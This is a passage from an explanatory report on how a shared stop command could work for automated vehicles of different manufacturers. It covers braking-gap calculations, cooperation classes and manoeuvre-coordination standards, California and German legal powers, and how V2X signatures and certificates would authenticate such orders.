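The project tested its ideas in traffic simulations and with prototype vehicles and roadside units. Such trials can show that messages reach a car and that the car can act on them, but they are weak evidence that competing manufacturers would let a roadside unit influence their production cars, or that authorities would install the units in enough places. The idea is still useful for a shared stop signal, because a common list of free stopping places would help cars of every make without revealing how any manufacturer's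 cars drive.

### Stop commands in car parks

In automated valet parking, the driver gets out at the entrance and the empty car parks itself. The standard ISO 23374-1 covers different ways of dividing the work between the car and the car park. The car may do most of the driving, or sensors in the car park may locate it and detect obstacles while a computer there sends it a path to follow. ETSI has defined messages for the second arrangement, which it calls vehicle marshalling.

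A car that depends on the building in this way must brake whenever the building sends a stop command, because the building's sensors may detect a hazard, such as a child running out from behind a pillar, before the car can. The car must also stop if valid messages no longer arrive, because it has no other source for its path. In the ENSEMBLE platoon, losing contact was not a reason to stop.

This is reasonable mainly because the cars move slowly. At 10 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops within a metre. A car of another make that brakes half as hard needs about one metre more. At 100 km/h, the same difference in braking adds 96 metres. A stationary car in a car park also faces little danger from behind, and an employee can walk over to it.

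At the IAA motor show in Munich in 2021, manufacturers and suppliers demonstrated building-guided driverless parking with cars of several makes. The demonstration is good evidence that one building can guide cars from competing companies, but it doesn't show much about what happens when a building has to stop dozens of them at once and then get them moving again. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz obtained approval in 2022 for the best-known system in regular use, in a garage at Stuttgart airport, but only for certain Mercedes models.

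### Stopping a whole mine

Operators of autonomous mines have more experience stopping many machines at once. Their driverless lorries carry ore along private roads, directed from a control room, and ISO 17757 sets safety requirements for such machines. Staff can usually stop all the driverless machines in an area or on the whole site, from the control room or with a portable transmitter. A lorry that loses its connection to the site's network normally stops and waits.

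Both kinds of stop make sense on a site where the operator controls who enters. Other vehicles generally need permission and tracking equipment to enter the autonomous area, so the system knows where they are. Staff can also reach a stopped lorry without getting through a traffic jam. Stopping the whole site interrupts production, but it is unlikely to keep an ambulance from reaching someone nearby.

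Some mines run machines of more than one make. At Roy Hill, an iron ore mine in Western Australia, the operator has converted both Caterpillar and Hitachi lorries to driverless operation with technology from a third company, ASI Mining. The lorries can obey the same control system because ASI Mining has fitted its own equipment to both makes. Manufacturers on public roads would each have to build a system that could work with the others', which Caterpillar and Hitachi did not have to do.

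### What an open road lacks

ENSEMBLE's lorries, the parking systems and the mines all depended on identifying which vehicles were taking part. In ENSEMBLE, a lorry could join only after it confirmed that the messages came from the vehicle directly ahead. It used the position and length broadcast by the other lorry to calculate the distance between them, which had to match its own radar measurement to within about 5 metres. If another vehicle was driving alongside the lorry ahead, the system waited until it could tell them apart.

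A car on an open road could make the same comparison for a vehicle it can see, but not for one hidden behind a lorry. Vehicles that send V2X messages also change their radio identities from time to time to protect their owners' privacy. ENSEMBLE left this function out of its tests, and Mascalchi and colleagues note that a platooning protocol for real roads would have to handle these changes. The greater difficulty is that a message can stop only cars with a radio, while the driver of an old van behind them learns that they are stopping from their brake lamps.

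Knowing each vehicle's capabilities was less important than one might expect. The ENSEMBLE lorries shared their intended speeds and how quickly they could accelerate, but not how hard they could brake. The planned driverless version would have needed braking information, which no sensor or algorithm available in 2022 could estimate reliably. In the version that drove near Barcelona, a wide gap and an alert driver made up for the missing information, as low speed does in a car park. A line of driverless cars at 100 km/h has no alert driver or low speed to compensate, and it can keep a wide gap only if other drivers do not keep moving into it.

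The lorries in the ENSEMBLE platoon braked without any one lorry or control room coordinating them. Each responded to the lorries ahead and could tell from their order in the line whose messages mattered most. This approach is the part of the trials that transfers most easily to public roads, because cars in a lane also have an order. It works less well when a car is changing lanes or approaching a junction, because several vehicles may be relevant at once.

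A coordinator becomes much more useful once the vehicles have stopped. Staff in a mine's control room can see where all the lorries are standing, decide which should move first and lift the stop when the danger has passed. After a motorway stop involving ten manufacturers, each company could at best do this for its own cars. One company might tell its cars to drive on while another's were still blocking the lane ahead.

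## Why would one stop command produce different stops?

Even if every manufacturer built its automated vehicles to obey the same radio message meaning "stop", the vehicles could still collide while obeying it, because the message doesn't specify how hard to brake, where to come to rest or how long to stay there. Each manufacturer would fill in these details in its own software. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), which prepares a European standard on coordinated driving, raises the general problem of how to ensure that cooperating vehicles with different protocol versions, antennas and software carry out a shared procedure "in the same manner".

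### Two cars, 30 metres apart

Two cars are travelling in the same lane at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with 30 metres between them. Both receive the command at the same instant and start braking immediately. The leader's software treats the command as an emergency and brakes at 8 m/s². The follower's software treats it as a trigger for an ordinary minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and brakes at 4 m/s², the highest target deceleration that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows.

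A car's braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so the leader stops in about 48 metres and the follower needs about 96. The follower has only 78 metres, the 30-metre gap plus the leader's 48. When the leader stops, the follower is 6 metres behind it and still travelling at 50 km/h, and it hits the leader at about 43 km/h.

Both cars obeyed the command, and neither has a fault. If the car that brakes more gently had been in front, they would have stopped 78 metres apart. Tests with cars of a single make would not reveal the problem, because two cars that both brake at 8 m/s², or both at 4 m/s², stop with the original 30 metres between them.

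In practice the follower would not keep braking gently while its radar showed the leader getting rapidly closer. Suppose its own collision avoidance raises the braking from 4 to 8 m/s² after t seconds. Its total stopping distance in metres is then

48.2 + 13.9t − t²,

which must not exceed 78.2. The follower therefore has about 2.7 seconds to react. If it brakes harder after one second, it stops 17 metres behind the leader. After two seconds it stops 6 metres behind, and after three it hits the leader at about 23 km/h. A working system should notice the shrinking gap well within 2.7 seconds, so collision avoidance would probably prevent this crash.

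However, the command then makes very little difference. Without it, if the follower had reacted to the leader's braking after half a second and braked at 8 m/s², it would have stopped 16 metres behind, so the command improved the gap by one metre.

Avoiding the collision also depends on how hard the follower can brake. If worn tyres or a heavy load limit it to 6 m/s², it must switch to harder braking within 1.7 seconds. Braking harder can also endanger the car behind. Suppose a third car is 30 metres behind the follower and also brakes at 4 m/s². If the follower switches after one second, it stops in 61 metres, which leaves the third car 91 metres to stop when it needs 96. The third car must brake harder too, or it will hit the follower at about 23 km/h.

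### Four classes of cooperation

SAE's J3216 scheme helps show what kind of agreement a stop command would need. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024) orders the scheme's four classes from A to D by how much cooperation they involve. It is part of an EU-funded glossary that reproduces SAE's 2021 definitions.

In class A, status sharing, a vehicle or roadside unit reports on itself and its surroundings. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) gives the motto "Here I am, and here is what I see". Cars with human drivers can take part. Most existing stop notices belong to this class.

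In Class B, intent sharing, the sender also shares its plans. Receivers don't have to act on them, and FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) specifies that everyone must drive competently whatever the others do. So an announcement that car A is about to stop is still a stop notice.

In class C, agreement seeking, a vehicle may also propose what others should do. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) describes an exchange in which the parties can accept a plan, reject it or work towards a different one. Cars that agreed on where and how to stop would be using class C.

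A stop command belongs in class D, prescriptive cooperation, whose motto is "I will do as directed". According to FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025), this class relies on an earlier understanding that the receiver will follow certain commands in certain circumstances, and does not require the receiver to be willing. A taxi company has such an understanding with its own cars, and a transport authority may have the power to direct any relevant road user. Cars A and B have no such understanding, because their makers compete and have never agreed to obey each other.

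A class D arrangement therefore depends less on the radio message than on the makers agreeing beforehand what a car must do when it is told to "stop", because no message can establish that agreement during an emergency. A car under direct human control cannot take part because its equipment cannot carry out the order.

J3216 only provides vocabulary. Its current edition, SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), does not imply any particular communications protocol and states that nothing in it should suggest that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe. SAE has worked out at least one class D function in more detail, with a test procedure, in *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024), but in that function roadside equipment directs cars as they merge.

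### How cars negotiate a manoeuvre

Two documents are meant to let vehicles of different makes plan a manoeuvre together. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023) defines a protocol and messages for use between vehicles. ETSI is drafting the European counterpart, TS 103 561. Häfner and colleagues explain that the two differ in how vehicles reach agreement. Under J3186, vehicles negotiate explicitly, so each has confirmation at the end that all have agreed to the same manoeuvre. Under the European draft, vehicles share the paths they plan and the paths they would like, and may have to infer from a changed path that another vehicle has agreed.

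ETSI illustrates this with a car that needs to change lanes. Every equipped vehicle regularly broadcasts its "reference trajectory", which is its current planned path. If another vehicle blocks the lane change, the car also broadcasts a "requested trajectory". The vehicle with right of way compares the request with its own plan. If it accepts the request, it slows down a little and broadcasts a new reference trajectory, which signals acceptance to the first car. If the two plans still conflict, both vehicles use a fallback, usually slowing down.

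An extension of this method allows explicit acceptance and refusal. It also lets vehicles attach a "cooperation cost" to each path, from −1 for the best path a vehicle could get with everyone's help to +1 for the greatest effort it would make for another vehicle. No standard formula exists for this value, so 0.5 from one make may represent much more inconvenience than 0.5 from another. The difference hardly matters when a car is deciding whether to let another car in, but in an emergency, cars could distribute the risk badly if they used these values to decide which of them should brake hardest.

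*Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, 2026) provides some practical evidence for the European approach. In a proving-ground test, a neighbouring car signalled a planned cut-in, and a prototype with a Level 3 motorway system slowed down to make room. The test shows that two cars can negotiate a gap in real time, but it is weak evidence about emergency stops, which involve more cars and allow less time.

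### What a stop command has to settle

A command must first specify which vehicles it covers. Existing standards provide most of the tools for this. ETSI describes addressing individual vehicles by their station numbers or sending a message to a geographical area. Europe's hazard message, the DENM, can already state where an event is, how far away it matters and which direction of traffic it affects. But someone still has to choose the area. A circle with a 500-metre radius around a collapsed bridge would also cover cars that have already crossed it and cars on a road underneath. Cars that stop just inside the edge of the area may be in the path of cars just outside it that are still travelling at 100 km/h.

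The command must also specify how soon and how hard to brake. In one of ETSI's examples, a police vehicle asks a car to stop with "safe deceleration", which could describe the braking of both cars in the collision above. UN Regulation No. 157 sets an upper target for deceleration during an MRM but no minimum, and it does not cover outside commands. A shared command needs both a minimum and a maximum, because the difference between the two cars' braking caused the crash.

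Existing texts do not set a single stopping place either. ISO 23793-1 leaves the type of stop to the manufacturer, and in ETSI's examples the stopping place varies with the purpose. A police officer may immobilise a car where it is or lead it to a safer place, while a roadside unit sends a wrong-way driver an instruction to stop on the right. If a general command left the choice open, a car in the middle lane might move towards the shoulder just as a car in the right-hand lane braked in its path. Two cars might also head for the same free space.

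The stop command needs exceptions for some places, such as level crossings and tunnels. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h receives the command 20 metres before a railway level crossing. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop, so its front ends up 4 metres past the first rail. It should brake harder or drive across, depending on what is on the other side. In a tunnel fire, cars approaching the fire should stop, but cars that have passed it should drive out, so the same command would be wrong for the second group. ETSI's police and wrong-way examples do not cover such places. Traffic law generally forbids stopping on a level crossing, but it was not written to determine whether software should put that ban above an emergency command.

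A traffic light avoids several of these difficulties. ETSI points out that a red light is a kind of prescriptive message. It works for vehicles with very different brakes because it fixes where they must stop, at the stop line, and lets each vehicle choose its own deceleration. Road authorities also place stop lines so that vehicles don't stop on level crossings. A radio command could specify a stopping place too, if the danger were far enough ahead and the vehicles' maps agreed on the location. This would not help the two cars 30 metres apart if they had to stop immediately.

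Whether vehicles should acknowledge a command is closer to being settled. ETSI's study allows a vehicle to answer yes or no explicitly, or the sender to infer the answer from the vehicle's regular position reports. A vehicle that refuses a police stop must give a clear reason, such as having detected suspicious behaviour. For commands from roadside equipment, ETSI suggests that vehicles might have to record why they did not comply, so an authority can check later.

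ETSI also suggests ranking these roadside commands by purpose, from level 0 for police interceptions and inspections, through level 1 for safety and level 2 for emergency services, down to level 7 for public transport priority. The list is only an example, but if lower levels take precedence, a routine inspection would outrank a command to avoid a collision. Manufacturers would need a fixed ranking before a car could choose between conflicting commands.

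Acknowledgements help most when the sender is addressing a few known vehicles. If a roadside unit broadcasts to everyone within range, silence may mean that a car refused, the message was lost or the car has no radio. ETSI notes that fewer individual replies may be better in dense traffic, to keep the radio load down. A car should not wait for its neighbours to acknowledge before it starts braking, because at 100 km/h it covers 14 metres in half a second.

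### Ending the stop

An expiry time can keep a stop command from lasting forever, but a timer can also run out too soon. *Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (Casimiro, Ekenstedt and Schiller, 2019) revises an earlier protocol that had this problem. The earlier protocol gave a car permission to cross a junction for a fixed time. If the car had to stop halfway across, the timer could run out and the protocol could let another car enter, leaving only a separate safety system to prevent a collision.

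They replaced the timer with a release message that the crossing car sends once it has left the junction. The other cars might wait indefinitely if this message is lost, so the waiting cars also check regularly, from position and map data, whether the crossing car has gone.

A car that has obeyed a stop command also has to decide when to move again. It can work out whether another car has left a junction, but it probably can't tell whether a bridge two kilometres ahead has become safe, or whether the police have finished with an incident around the corner. It may stay in the lane long after the danger has passed if it relies only on a release message, or drive off too early if it relies only on a timer.

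A DENM expires after ten minutes unless the sender sets a different time, and the sender can cancel it early. This suits a warning, because a driver who no longer sees it still watches the road. When a stop command expires, the car could instead request instructions from its operator or a road authority.

In one ETSI example of an orderly release, a roadside camera detects a car entering a motorway exit in the wrong direction. The roadside unit orders the car to stop, then suitable nearby cars, and checks that they have stopped. The unit tells the first car to reverse or turn round, and lets the others go once that car is facing the right way. If the nearby cars are badly placed, the unit calls for a patrol instead.

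In this example, the same roadside unit sends the stop command and releases the cars, and it can detect all of them. A command from car A would be much harder to end. A's radio might fail after a crash, or A might be towed away without sending a release. A standard would have to name someone else who could release the other cars, and no existing standard appears to do this for vehicles of several makes on an open road.

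### How much of its plan must a car reveal?

Each car could fill in the details of its own stop if it knew what the others were about to do. Researchers at Miguel Hernández University in Spain and Toyota's American research arm have simulated how much this knowledge helps, though for lane changes rather than stops.

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting traffic on a simulated 5-kilometre motorway with three lanes in each direction. A fifth of the vehicles were lorries. In the baseline, a car assumed that the vehicles immediately around it would keep their current speeds. With intent sharing, it knew almost exactly the planned paths of the vehicles immediately behind it and of all those up to 500 metres ahead. To change lanes, a car could request that one vehicle in the next lane make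 room by braking at 2 m/s² for a second.

At 15 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the share of coordinated lane changes that succeeded rose from 57% to 85%. At 25 vehicles, it rose from 41% to 79%. When a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane, the increases were similar, from 55% to 85% and from 47% to 79%. Most failures occurred because traffic developed differently than predicted after the cars had agreed.

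These gains are probably larger than real cars would achieve. In the intent-sharing case, the simulation used the same rules to plan the vehicles' paths and to move them, so few cars did anything unexpected. The baseline was also simple, although a version that assumed constant acceleration did about as well. An ADS with good prediction software might need shared plans less than these figures suggest.

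*Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026), the second study, allowed a car to ask a vehicle farther back if the nearest one in the next lane could not help. It ran 20 simulations of 200 seconds at each of five traffic densities. Between 70 and 80% of the coordinations used the nearest vehicle, 20 to 30% used the second, about 0.5% used the third, and none used the fourth. Considering more vehicles increased the number of successful lane changes without noticeably lowering the success rate.

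The negotiation in this study has three steps: the car that needs help sends a request every 100 milliseconds, a car that agrees sends responses at the same rate, and the first car then confirms. If they have not agreed within 500 milliseconds, the attempt ends. The messages identify both cars and the manoeuvre, and give the times when it starts and should finish. The manoeuvre may take at most eight seconds.

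Each vehicle broadcasts its planned path at least once a second, and sooner if the plan changes significantly. In the 2026 study, a plan covers the next five seconds, or 139 metres at a steady 100 km/h. A car would need plans from every vehicle in the 500 metres ahead, which is roughly 23 to 38 vehicles with three lanes and the densities in the 2025 study. The plans do not contain camera images or software, but a competitor that recorded them for months could learn a good deal about when a make of car brakes, changes lanes or gives way.

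Even a five-second plan is too short to cover a gentle emergency stop. A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 6.9 seconds to stop. After five seconds it is still travelling at 28 km/h and has nearly 8 metres to go, so its first message would not show where it will stop. Häfner and colleagues suggest that all vehicles could share at least the next 3 to 5 seconds of their plans, which would leave the same gap. Manufacturers could share a longer plan or add the expected stopping place as a separate item. The second option would reveal less.

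The success rates are also a poor guide to how a negotiated stop would perform. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues kept coordinations at least 500 metres apart in the 2025 study and at least 400 metres apart in 2026 so that they would not interfere with one another, but an emergency stop would make many neighbouring cars negotiate at once. When a coordinated lane change fails, the car can usually stay in its lane and try again, whereas a car that fails to agree on a stop still has to act without an agreement.

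### Three designs for a shared stop

Manufacturers could choose among at least three designs for the stop command, leaving aside how a car would verify that a command is genuine. A bare stop bit carries only the instruction to stop. A bounded command also sets a deadline for starting to brake and a minimum and maximum deceleration. In a negotiated stop, the cars exchange planned paths and agree on how each will stop.

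The gap that two cars need when they start at the same speed v is

g = v × T + (v² / 2) × (1 / a_min − 1 / a_max),

where T is the longest time by which the follower may start braking after the leader, and a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest permitted decelerations. This assumes the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as allowed and the follower as gently as allowed.

Suppose the bounded command requires cars to start braking within 0.5 seconds and to hold their deceleration between 3.5 and 4 m/s². At 100 km/h, the cars would need a gap of 27.7 metres, 13.9 for the delay and 13.8 for the difference in braking, so the two cars in the example would just avoid a collision. If the lower limit were 3 m/s², they would need 46 metres.

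| | Bare stop bit | Bounded command | Negotiated stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer discloses | That its cars obey the signal | That its cars can keep to the deadline and the braking range | Planned paths, updated at least every second, and which proposals its cars accept |
| Gap needed at 100 km/h | 48 m if cars brake at 4 to 8 m/s² and start together; 62 m with a 0.5 s delay | 28 m with the limits above | Depends on what the cars agree |
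| What it can guarantee | Working cars that receive and obey it will stop | Two cars at the same speed and at least 28 m apart will not collide if both keep to the limits | Cars will not collide if they agree on compatible paths in time and keep to them |
| Main weakness | Each make fills in the details differently | Fails on ice, with smaller gaps or when a car must brake harder | The cars may not agree in time |

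Sending only a stop bit protects trade secrets best, but it gives the car behind almost nothing to rely on. This might be adequate at car-park speeds. On a motorway, safety would depend on each car's collision avoidance, which the cars need anyway.

The bounded command makes stops much safer while requiring manufacturers to disclose very little. A test laboratory could measure a car's delay and deceleration on a track without seeing its software, and other manufacturers would learn only that the car had passed. ENSEMBLE's lorry makers similarly agreed on capabilities rather than control software.

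The guarantee has strict conditions, though. If the follower is travelling at 110 km/h and the leader at 100, the gap must be about 52 metres instead of 28. On ice, a car may be unable to brake at even 2 m/s². If a deer runs in front of the leader, the leader must be free to brake at 8 m/s², which is outside the range the follower was relying on. The follower still needs its own collision avoidance for these cases.

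Cars can handle some of these differences by negotiating the stop. They could agree that the leader will brake more gently because the follower is heavier, or that one will use the shoulder while the other stays in its lane. A fixed range can't provide for either arrangement. But the guarantee depends on the cars reaching an agreement, and they may not. Manufacturers also have to disclose their cars' plans during normal driving so that negotiations start with good predictions.

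The bounded command and negotiation could work together. Each car would start braking within the fixed range as soon as it accepted the command. While the cars slowed, those that could negotiate might agree on better stopping places, and the rest would continue as the command required. Manufacturers unwilling to share planned paths could still take part in the basic stop, although their cars would be less likely to get a place on the shoulder.

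## Who could order every vehicle to stop, and how would a vehicle know the order is genuine?

Nobody can currently stop every automated vehicle on a road with a single message. A passenger can ask one car to pull over, a police officer can wave it down, and a taxi company can halt its own fleet. An order that worked for all makes would need a sender with the legal power to give it, and each vehicle would need a way to check that the order came from that sender.

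### Five possible senders

Passengers have the narrowest power to order a stop. The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to give the people on board a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). The 2026 rules in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* require driverless passenger cars to have two-way communication with remote staff, so a passenger has someone to ask. Neither set of rules gives passengers any control over other vehicles.

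Police officers and firefighters can order vehicles to stop, because traffic law generally obliges drivers to obey an officer's directions. California extends this to automated vehicles by making manufacturers certify that their automated driving systems comply with the state's vehicle code. However, a car may not recognize an officer's directions. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) quotes a July letter in which the US regulator NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that a stationary Waymo in Austin forced an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting to reverse and take another route.

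A road operator can close a lane with signs, barriers or a red light. All drivers must obey these, and they work for cars without a radio, but the operator can use them only where it has equipment or can send a crew.

The manufacturer or fleet operator has the most practical power to stop vehicles, since it already has a data link to every car it runs. Regulators can stop a whole fleet by acting against the company. The California DMV may suspend a deployment permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", and the company must then stop deploying the affected vehicles with the automated feature enabled until the department is satisfied that it has dealt with the problem. The company can ask for a hearing, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. A suspension can cover an entire make, but because it works by withdrawing the company's permission to operate, it does little for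 cars a few seconds away from a collapsed bridge.

A vehicle has no authority of its own to order another to stop. If car A's radar fails, car A's manufacturer has no legal right to make car B stop, even if stopping would be wise. A stop signal from a police car has authority only because a police officer is using the car.

### California orders vehicles to leave

California has gone further than most places in letting officials address a whole fleet. Its legislature passed AB 1777 in 2024, adding section 38751 to the Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), which took effect on 1 July 2026. The section allows an emergency response official to send a manufacturer an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies a location and directs automated vehicles to leave or avoid the area. These officials include dispatchers, police officers and first responders, but the definition is open-ended. The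 manufacturer then has two minutes to instruct its fleet.

The message is therefore not a stop command, which makes sense for a fire or a shooting, where a stationary car may be in the crews' way. To stop a particular vehicle, an official can instead call a dedicated telephone line, which the manufacturer must answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Most driverless cars must also have a voice link for officials standing nearby. If a car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car themselves.

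The two-minute limit applies to the manufacturer's instruction, and the section sets no deadline for the last car to leave. A car at 50 km/h covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so it could enter the area and drive out the other side before the two minutes were up. The section also has no rule for a car whose exits are all blocked.

California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states the duty more strongly than the adopted rules, which follow the law's wording. The announcement describes a temporary "do not enter" zone that vehicles already inside must leave, and warns that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension. According to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters had complained that the draft definitions added requirements that were not in the law,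 and the department cut them back.

The official who sends the message sets how long it lasts and can extend it. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had argued for this, saying that some incidents restrict a road for days, while others allow traffic to return before all the crews have left.

Section 38751 covers only vehicles operating without a human operator on board, so it excludes a privately owned Level 3 car with someone in the driver's seat. On a plain reading, it also excludes planned events, because it defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. San Francisco nevertheless kept robotaxis out of parts of the northern waterfront from 10 am to 6 pm over three days for Fleet Week in October 2026, while taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers could still enter, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The city cited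 congestion and pedestrian safety, so it presumably relied on another power or on the companies' agreement.

A second Californian law, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, comes closer to a true stop command (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246*, 2026). From 1 July 2028, remote staff for commercial vehicles without manual controls must be able to turn a vehicle off and keep it stationary until an emergency response official directs otherwise. Like a factory emergency stop, this order holds until someone lifts it, and the law specifies who can. The order still applies to one company's vehicle at a time.

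Congress may extend the Californian approach. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would let any federal, state or local agency ask a company to keep its vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, with extensions. Driverless vehicles would have to comply within two minutes or through a process that the Secretary of Transportation would set. They would also have to obey every emergency order that binds a human driver, which could include an order to stop. Agencies would still send geofence notices through each company.

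### Germany puts one person in charge of each car

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have a "technical supervisor", a human who can deactivate the car during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The car's keeper must ensure that someone fills this role. When the supervisor orders a stop, the car must come to a standstill in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, so the car chooses where to stop.

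Neither California's rules nor the German act provides for a radio order that cars of all makes must obey. California gives officials a way to reach a fleet quickly, while the German act is clearer about who is responsible for an individual car. A German police officer can direct traffic, and an automated car must follow the traffic rules addressed to drivers, but to stop cars that are out of sight, the officer has to go through the cars' supervisors.

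The German act also requires the radio link to be secure. If the link breaks, or someone gains unauthorised access to it, the car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. A network failure could therefore cause a mass stop, as may have happened in Wuhan. An attacker who cannot forge a stop command might also be able to stop cars by disrupting the link. The California DMV instead requires manufacturers to monitor the link continuously, use a redundant network, and describe what the car can do if the connection is lost or degraded. This could allow a car to continue to a better stopping place.

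### Through the control centre or straight to the vehicle

An order can reach a vehicle through its company's control centre, as in California, or directly by V2X radio.

The direct route is much faster, because a V2X message arrives in about a tenth of a second. If an officer has to contact ten companies in turn, at 30 seconds each, the last company receives the message after five minutes and may not instruct its cars until the seventh minute. A shared service that forwarded one message to every company would remove most of this delay. It would be fairly easy to build because it would carry only a location, a duration and the sender's identity.

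Control centres have better coverage than direct transmitters, at least for now. They can reach every car they supervise over the mobile network, wherever it is, without the cars needing V2X radios. A direct transmitter with a range of 300 metres covers about 0.28 square kilometres, so an authority would need at least 18 of them to cover a five-square-kilometre evacuation zone, and more where buildings block the signal. For a local danger, a single transmitter may be enough, because a car approaching at 100 km/h takes almost 11 seconds to cover 300 metres and can stop within about 110 metres if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s².

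The control centres look weakest in a large emergency. During the San Francisco blackout, city officials could not reach Waymo until Mayor Daniel Lurie called, according to CBS News. A Waymo manager later accepted responsibility for the "communication gaps". Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* reports that officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators that connecting to the company could take up to three minutes even in other emergencies. That is six times California's current limit.

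SB 1246 tries to fix this by requiring enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous remote sessions that a manufacturer's own planning identifies, and enough staff to respond immediately. But GovBuddy's text makes an exception to the staffing duty when wider telecommunications failures outside the manufacturer's control cut off a vehicle. The exception is fair, since a taxi company cannot repair a phone network, but it means the duty may lapse in an earthquake, when a city would most need to clear its roads.

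Direct radio would keep working without a mobile network. Roadside transmitters need backup power, but a transmitter in a fire engine has its own supply. With direct orders, however, no one at the company can look at the cars' cameras, spread the stops out along the road or catch a mistake, such as a dispatcher typing the wrong junction, before the order takes effect.

Neither route lets the officer confirm that the car has obeyed. A firefighter about to run a hose in front of a stationary car needs to know that it will stay there. California's draft rules required an indicator, visible to responders outside the vehicle, that showed when it would remain stopped. The department dropped this requirement, and SFMTA objected that the change made emergency response more hazardous. The adopted rules require only an indicator inside the cabin showing that the automated technology is engaged.

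### How a vehicle checks who sent an order

California's system leaves most of the checking to the manufacturers, so two companies may verify the same dispatcher in different ways. Officials may send a geofencing message by any commonly available means of communication, which could include a phone call or an electronic form. An official who wants to send such messages must first notify the manufacturer, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. The manufacturer can use that time to set up a password or a number to call back. Manufacturers must also certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands".

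There is no time to confirm a direct order by phone, so the vehicle has to check it by itself. V2X systems already use digital signatures to check warnings this way. The main North American standard is IEEE 1609.2, and the European standard, ETSI TS 103 097, builds on it.

Each transmitter has a pair of mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the content of each message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly use that key to create one. If someone alters even one digit of the message, the check fails.

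The receiver also has to verify whose public key it is using. The sender supplies a certificate, a short file containing the public key and signed by a certificate authority. A higher authority has signed that authority's own certificate, and the chain ends at a root authority whose key is already stored in the car. Cars of two makes can verify each other's messages if they accept the same root authorities, or if their root authorities recognise one another. Their manufacturers do not have to share driving data. The check itself needs no internet connection.

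The message also includes when, and often where, the sender created it. A vehicle can therefore reject a genuine order that an attacker recorded at one bridge and rebroadcast at another the next day.

A certificate can also limit what its holder may send. It lists the applications it covers and can grant specific permissions within each one. In Europe, for example, an ordinary car's certificate does not allow it to claim to be an emergency vehicle in its regular messages, and receivers should reject the claim if it tries. Certificates can be restricted to a region too. In the same way, a road authority's certificate might permit stop commands only on its own roads, while car A's certificate would permit only notices. Most of the technology exists, but governments and manufacturers would have to agree on a new permission and on who may hold it.

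### Changing names and cancelling certificates

If a car used the same certificate every day, anyone with a few receivers could track its owner around town. Cars therefore switch between pseudonym certificates, which do not name the car or its owner. The American design provides about 20 for each week. European policy allows up to 100 to be valid at once, each for no more than a week. A car obtains them by identifying itself to an enrolment authority with a long-term certificate that it does not use on the road. The authorities keep separate records so that no single authority can easily trace a car's trips.

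Police and road authorities need less privacy when they order traffic to stop. The order should arguably name the agency that issued it, so that people can complain and a court can find out who sent it. The sender's certificate could include a fixed agency number even if the patrol car goes back to pseudonyms for its ordinary messages.

Someone will eventually steal or misuse a transmitter. The American design includes a revocation list, which lets cars recognise and ignore all the pseudonym certificates of a cancelled device. Europe mostly relies on refusing to issue new certificates to a misbehaving car. A European car may download its certificates up to about three months ahead, so it could keep signing valid messages for weeks after the authorities notice the problem.

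A delay of some weeks may be tolerable for hazard warnings, since receivers check them against their own sensors, but it would be far too long for stop commands. An authority could make stop-command certificates valid for only one day, so that a stolen transmitter would be useless by the next morning. But fire engines that could not renew their certificates after an earthquake would also lose their power to order a stop on the second day. A revocation list avoids this problem only for cars that have received the latest version, which also requires a connection. One compromise would be a certificate that normally lasts a day but that a senior official can extend locally in a declared disaster, although somebody could abuse that power too.

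### A genuine signature on a false message

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key sent a message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. A properly certified car with a faulty sensor can sign a warning about an obstacle that is not there. An attacker who has taken over a roadside unit's software can make it sign any message, and an honest police officer may sign an order that closes the wrong bridge.

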